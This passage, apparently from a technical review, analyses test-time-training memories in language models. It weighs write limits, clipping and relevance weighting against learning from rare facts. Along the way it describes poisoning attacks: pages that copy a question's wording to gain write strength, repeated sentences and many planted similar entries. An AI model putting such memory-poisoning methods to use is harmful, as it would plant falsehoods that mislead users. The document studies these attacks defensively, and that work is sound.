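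The task was to render moving scenes from new viewpoints, given 32 images from a video, and the aim was to reduce overfitting and forgetting over long sequences. The moving-average anchor gave the best images but only halves the speed of a steady push. A fixed anchor stops the push and still gave better images than no anchor. These results show that an anchor can improve a memory's ordinary performance, but the experiments included no hostile input, so they don't measure how much protection an anchor gives.

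The importance estimate adds another weakness because the pull on a chunk's update uses importance values from earlier chunks. A weight that has hardly moved before therefore gets almost no pull the first time a hostile chunk changes it. The total of 4.5 for a fixed anchor holds only if the pull on every weight has a positive minimum.

A firmer option is to cap the distance from the reference directly. Wu proposes limiting each row's patch to a fixed multiple of the original row's length, but has not tested it. The cap would have to apply during writing, because trimming only the final memory can give a different result. Suppose w is ½, the targets are 4 and then −2, and the cap is 1. Without a cap, a patch that starts at 0 goes to 2 and back to 0, so there is nothing to trim at the end. With the cap applied after every write, the patch goes to 1 and then to −0.5.

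Wu's separate patch also makes some damage reversible. Clearing the whole patch restores the original model. In the version where the writing network doesn't read the memory, clearing selected rows at the end gives the same patch as if they had never been written to. An operator who knew which rows a hostile page had changed could therefore undo its writes, but would also lose any legitimate content in those rows.

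## What the limits cost in learning from rare and surprising input

A limit on large writes also slows the memory's learning from honest text that contains new information. The examples below use keys of length one, η = 0.8 and a clipping threshold of c = 1.

Suppose a letter gives a door code once. The memory returns (0, 0) for the code's key, and the correct value is (0, 3). The write stores (0, 2.4) without clipping and (0, 0.8) with it. Both point in the right direction, so a model that rescales its readouts would at first return the same answer in either case. If later tokens with overlapping keys then add (0.5, 0) to each readout, the unclipped one turns by 12 degrees and the clipped one by 32, so later text can interfere with the clipped fact more easily.

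Clipping hinders corrections more, because the memory still holds the old answer. Suppose a contract names Leeds as the delivery address on many pages, and an amendment at the end changes it to Hull. The memory returns (3, 0) for Leeds, and the amendment's value is (0, 3) for Hull. One unclipped write changes the answer to (0.6, 2.4), which is mostly Hull, while one clipped write changes it only to (2.43, 0.57), which is still mostly Leeds. With clipping, the amendment would have to appear three times before the answer was closer to Hull than to Leeds.

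A change of topic can make many stored associations outdated at once. When an e-mail thread turns from holiday plans to an invoice, some keys may need values that lie 3 away from the stored ones. One unclipped write reduces this distance to 0.6, while clipping makes the same reduction take three writes. An adaptive threshold can be much slower. If it follows the median of the last 100 gradient lengths, and those were about 0.1 during the holiday talk, it stays near 0.1 for roughly the first fifty tokens about the invoice. During that time, even a token whose gradient has length 3 changes the stored value by only about 0.08.

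### A rare truth and a planted falsehood of the same size

If a forger had written the amendment, every number in the contract example would be the same. The argument behind this is short:

1. The limit decides how much to shrink a write from the length of its gradient alone.
2. A rare truth and a planted falsehood can have gradients of the same length.
3. The limit therefore shrinks both by the same factor.

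The first premise describes clipping with a fixed threshold. An upper bound on the step size is even less selective, because it doesn't depend on the gradient. The second premise holds because the gradient depends on the key, the value and the current memory, and none of these indicates whether the text is true.

The argument applies only to gradient lengths that honest text reaches. If honest text never produces a gradient longer than 5, clipping at 5 doesn't reduce learning from it and still shortens an outlier of length 1,000 to 5. A designer could look for this threshold by measuring gradients on a large and varied sample of ordinary documents. Any lower threshold gives more protection but reduces learning from the honest text that produces the longest gradients.

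Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful attacks are, compared with the benefit lost by shrinking honest writes. Suppose a share p of the writes that the limit shrinks is hostile, shrinking a hostile write prevents harm H, and shrinking an honest one loses benefit B. The limit then does more good than harm if pH is greater than (1 − p)B. If one in a thousand of these writes is hostile, H has to be more than 999 times B. That could be true for an assistant that can send money, but probably not for one that summarises novels.

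### Signals other than gradient size

The argument fails if the system can use something besides gradient length. It could check a passage's source, its agreement with other text, or its relevance to the user's question. Each check can separate some truths from some falsehoods, but attackers can write passages that pass some of these checks.

Agreement is the easiest to imitate. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), which describes a shared text memory for AI agents, lists content that contradicts established facts as a sign of a planted entry, but the genuine amendment in the contract also contradicts what came before it. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that an attacker can make a forged entry look ordinary, or plant so many similar entries that they become the norm.

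When several tokens in a chunk use the same memory slot, Zhao and Jones's model divides the slot's summed gradient by the number of tokens. They describe this as a consensus mechanism, and it stops one token from overriding many. But if one genuine token and four planted ones write to a slot with equal weight, four fifths of the update pulls towards the planted value.

The source of a text is harder to fake, because software outside the model can record it. An assistant could use a lower step size for fetched pages than for the user's own messages. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* notes a limit of this approach for signed memory entries. A signature proves that an authorised component wrote an entry, but not that the entry is true, and a hijacked plugin can still sign. A lower step size also means the assistant learns less from fetched pages, and people often ask it to fetch a page because the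 page contains something new.

*MemPoison* (2026) studies attacks on text memories that look harmless when they are stored. Several entries may become harmful only in combination, or an entry may take effect only in a later context. A filter that checks entries as they are stored must either admit these or block harmless information too. *MemPoison* excludes attacks on weights, but limits on fast weights also act when information is stored, so the same tradeoff applies to them.

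### Select-TTT

Relevance to the user's question has the most direct evidence of any signal in fast weights. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) added this signal to In-Place TTT, which normally writes every chunk with the same step size. They tested it on LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens each. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, uniform writing raised accuracy from 33.4 to 33.6 per cent, a gain of one question.

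Irrelevant chunks may have been diluting the relevant ones. The test set marks which chunks contain each answer, which made it possible to vary the step sizes for answer chunks and irrelevant chunks separately. Writing answer chunks more strongly raised accuracy from 33.6 to 37.8 per cent, while writing irrelevant chunks more strongly lowered it from 34.8 to 29.6 per cent. Too low a step size can therefore lower accuracy, but so can a high one applied to every chunk.

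The irrelevant chunks, however, were ordinary conversation about other matters, and nobody had written them to change an answer. Hostile text such as a forged amendment would count as highly relevant to a question about the delivery address.

A deployed model doesn't know which chunks contain the answer, so Select-TTT estimates it. The method takes the model's hidden state at each position in a chunk and passes it through the model's output layer, which gives a probability for every possible token. It then averages the negative logarithm of the probabilities of the question's tokens. The chunk's score sᵢ is the mean over the tenth of its positions with the lowest values, so a low score indicates relevance. For T chunks, the multiplier on a chunk's step size is

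λᵢ = min(M, T · exp(−sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ/τ))

The constant τ is 0.1 and sets how sharply the rule favours relevant chunks. Without the cap M, the multipliers average exactly 1, so the rule only redistributes writing strength. The cap is 10, so the default step size of 0.3 can rise to at most 3.

Suppose a history has 56 chunks that all have the same score, except for one whose score is 0.5 lower. Without the cap, that chunk's multiplier would be about 41 and the others' about 0.28. The cap lowers the 41 to 10 but leaves the others at 0.28. The average multiplier is then only 0.45, so the model writes less in total when the cap takes effect.

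The full method scored 37.4 per cent with the Llama model and 28.8 per cent with the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Qwen3 scored 25.4 per cent with uniform writing and 27.2 per cent with no test-time updates. On LoCoMo, another test of long conversations, the full method beat uniform writing by 1.5 points with Llama and 0.7 with Qwen3.

Wu and colleagues also removed the cap and the soft weighting. The soft weighting gives every chunk at least a small write. The table shows accuracy in per cent with the Llama model.

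| Soft weighting | Cap of 10 | All questions | Facts that changed over time | Facts the user gave in one session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 37.4 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| yes | no | 34.6 | 46.2 | 57.1 |
| no | yes | 30.4 | 42.3 | 51.4 |
| no | no | 23.0 | 21.8 | 37.1 |

With soft weighting, capping how strongly one chunk can write raised ordinary accuracy by 2.8 points overall, or 14 questions. The model answered about five more questions correctly on changed facts, which are the closest match to the contract's amendment, and about two fewer on facts from one session. But the comparison has only one cap value, and the cap limits the multiplier instead of the gradient, so a chunk with long values can still make a large write.

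The cap probably helps because the relevance estimate is often wrong. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, the top-ranked chunk contained the answer in only 20 per cent of cases, compared with about 9 per cent for two standard measures of relevance. Without a cap, one wrongly chosen chunk can receive most of the writing strength.

An attacker who can guess the question could copy its wording into a page, which should lower the page's score and raise its multiplier to as much as ten times the normal strength. Because the multipliers depend on one another, this would also weaken the writes of honest chunks, as in the example where their multipliers fell to 0.28. Weighting writes by relevance may therefore reduce dilution by ordinary text but give a targeted attack more influence than uniform writing would.

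### Evidence that better storage does not always help

The examples above assume a common account of test-time memory, in which a model benefits because its inner loop stores associations accurately. Liu, Elflein and colleagues found results, mainly in LaCT, that don't fit this account. If they are right that such layers don't work as memories, limits on writes might impair learning less than the examples suggest.

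When trained models took more inner-loop steps on the same input, the inner loss fell, but text prediction and image rendering got steadily worse. In another test, new models were trained from scratch with the sign of the inner-loop gradient reversed, so that every write worsened the fit between keys and values. Their perplexity was 16.19, against 16.43 with ordinary descent. Image rendering was slightly worse and image classification slightly better. Reading the memory with the key instead of the query also made little difference, with a perplexity of 16.18.

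The ascent result counts less against the memorisation account than it seems to, because these models use an inner-product loss. With that loss and a matrix memory, descent adds ηvkᵀ to the memory and ascent subtracts it. Liu and colleagues explain the result by a learned change of sign: the slow weights can cancel the effect of ascent by producing −v in place of v, and a memory that stores every value with its sign reversed still stores the association.

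With a squared loss, the slow weights could not cancel the change. Ascent would replace the factor I − ηkkᵀ in the delta rule with I + ηkkᵀ. At η = 0.5, repeating a key of length one ten times would multiply the old content along that key by 58, whatever values the slow weights produced. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about DeltaNet, the layers of Sun and colleagues, or Titans. Liu and colleagues expect their analysis to extend to Titans but have not tested it.

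The result with extra steps is more relevant to limits. Liu and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between training and use, because the slow weights were trained for a certain number of steps. Adding a clip to a finished model also changes the inner loop the slow weights were trained with. The same clip might do much less harm if the outer loop had trained with it from the start.

Inner-product memories such as LaCT and In-Place TTT give another reason to expect clipping to do little harm to learning from surprising input. Their gradients don't depend on surprise, so a clip shortens the writes of long values and has no special effect on corrections. If training includes the clip, the slow weights can learn to keep important values short enough to avoid clipping.

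The memorisation account is better supported for a squared loss, because the residual then determines the write. A clip therefore acts most strongly on corrections and new facts, as in the contract example. Yaad's Huber-type loss still did well on ordinary benchmarks, so the limits may do little harm on average even in these designs.

But averages can hide the loss of rare facts, as they did with the coarser updates in E²-TTT. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on a detail that appeared once, thousands of tokens earlier. A test of how much a limit impairs learning should therefore directly measure recall of facts mentioned only once.

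### How well fast weights recall a single mention

Behrouz and colleagues ran such tests on Titans by hiding one item in long filler text. The table shows percentage accuracy at 16,000 tokens for two kinds of hidden item.

| Model | Passkey | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Titans, memory without attention | 96.2 | 80.2 |
| Titans, memory output used as context for attention | 98.4 | 97.4 |
| Test-time training layer (Sun and colleagues) | 88.4 | 4.4 |
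| DeltaNet | 71.4 | 5.4 |

Titans shows that fast weights can keep a fact stated once. The other two memories mostly lost the number, and even at 2,000 tokens they retrieved it only 60 and 47 per cent of the time. This evidence doesn't establish that step-size ceilings cause the gap, because the designs also differ in momentum and forgetting.

Behrouz and colleagues removed momentum and forgetting from Titans one at a time. Accuracy in long contexts fell from 92.7 to 87.1 per cent without momentum and to 85.6 per cent without forgetting. They did not vary a step-size ceiling or a clipping threshold. Still, the drop without momentum suggests that tightly clipping the accumulated step Sₜ, as well as the gradient, could remove some of momentum's benefit.

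The 2025 reimplementation by Di Nepi and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it includes no hidden-item test. Memory improved their results over attention alone. In a film recommendation task, it raised the mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the right film is nearer the top of the list, from 0.34 to 0.44. They then froze the rest of a language model and trained only its memory on news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place. They suggest that the fixed projections that produce keys and values may not suit a memory that keeps changing. Their model was small, and predicting masked words in news differs from recalling one fact.

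*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results. Its design, TTT-E2E, updates some of a Transformer's feed-forward layers by predicting the next token of the text it reads. The table compares TTT-E2E with other designs on finding a passkey, with figures in per cent. All the designs except full attention can attend only to the last 8,000 tokens.

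| Design | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Attention window, no memory | 100 | 50 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| Window and Gated DeltaNet | 100 | 50 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| Window and LaCT-style memory | 98 | 43 | 22 | 10 | 1 |
| Window and TTT-E2E | 100 | 46 | 24 | 13 | 6 |

The window covers half of a 16,000-token text and a sixteenth of a 128,000-token one. Accuracy closely follows that share, so the models apparently found the passkey when it was inside the window and almost never when it was outside. The fast weights did not visibly help them find it, even though TTT-E2E predicted ordinary text slightly better than full attention did.

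A single mention may have so little effect more because of how the models were trained than because TTT-E2E averages its gradients over 1,000 tokens. Gated DeltaNet doesn't average its writes and did no better. Tandon and colleagues pretrained their models on sequences of 8,000 tokens, which the window covered completely, so training rarely required exact recall from the memory. Zhao and Jones saw something similar. Their models with full attention learned to close the gate on the memory's output almost completely, but models used the memory more when training usually restricted attention to 512 tokens.

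Zhao and Jones also give the clearest sign that a single write can be too weak. They hid five items in a text and let the model read it up to four times, updating the memory after each reading. In many cases, models without full attention found fewer than 10 per cent of the items after one reading and more than 50 per cent after two. Further readings raised the share above 70 per cent.

The update rule suggests why. Their step size is 1, but the memory's answer is a weighted average of eight slots, and each slot's update is multiplied by its weight. If the weights are equal and no other token uses those slots, one write closes at most

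8 × (1/8)² = 1/8

of the gap between the answer and the value. Two writes close 23 per cent and four close 41 per cent. A step size that looks large can thus have a small effect on the answer.

Rereading can recover some of the learning lost to a limit without removing the limit. The software could feed a contract that the user trusts through the model again, giving its amendment a second write of the same limited size. An attacker can also get extra writes by repeating a sentence within a page, and in the running example clipping raised the number needed only from 4 to 18. But the software decides which documents to reread. Each rereading takes as much computation as the first reading.

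### Leaving single mentions to attention or an external store

The fast weights can learn slowly without losing much if another part of the model can hold facts stated only once. Attention is the obvious candidate. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off the attention layers in three models that combine attention with recurrent layers, and retrieval accuracy fell to zero. When they kept only 15 per cent of the attention heads, retrieval stayed almost perfect.

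Training the recurrent part for recall doesn't close the gap. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compared attention with four fixed-size memories, including DeltaNet, on tokens that a model can predict by recalling earlier text. When that text was fewer than 512 tokens back, DeltaNet gave the right token about 11 per cent less probability than attention. One kind of recall training helped the four memories, mainly at longer distances, but all four still did worse than attention with ordinary training.

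A limit on the recurrent part could still affect retrieval by attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traced retrieval in such mixed models and found that the linear-attention layers build the query that the attention layers use to search. If a limit in a test-time memory weakened similar features, attention might search with the wrong query even though the right entry was still there. A hostile write to the memory could misdirect the search in the same way.

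A designer who lowers the step size and relies on attention to recall facts moves the security problem to attention, which retrieves planted falsehoods too. But if the attention window is limited, a falsehood that the memory stored only weakly loses most of its influence once it leaves the window.

An external store can keep single facts for longer than a window. Mouchon (2026) built one for images on top of a fixed encoder in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*. A small network predicts the encoder's output, and the store saves an example only when the prediction error is high. Surprise therefore triggers a complete write, whereas clipping would reduce it. On a stream of 1,000 image classes, saving only surprising examples halved the number stored. The system regularly replayed the stored examples to a slower classifier and kept 84.2 per cent accuracy on the oldest classes,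 compared with 83.7 per cent when it stored everything.

Mouchon keeps the store outside the weights because a separate entry stays unchanged, while a continually updated memory loses whatever it stops rewriting. In a second system, users taught a vision-language model facts in single sentences. After the system copied these facts to a permanent store and emptied the temporary one, it recalled 99.2 per cent of fifty facts. It gives stored facts priority over the model's existing knowledge, so a user needs to correct a landmark's altitude only once.

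A false statement would get the same priority. Before the system saves a message, the model checks only whether it states a fact worth remembering, so a well-written forgery would pass. But the store keeps each fact as a separate entry, which could include a record of its source. An operator who later discovered that the Hull amendment was forged could delete that entry without affecting the others.
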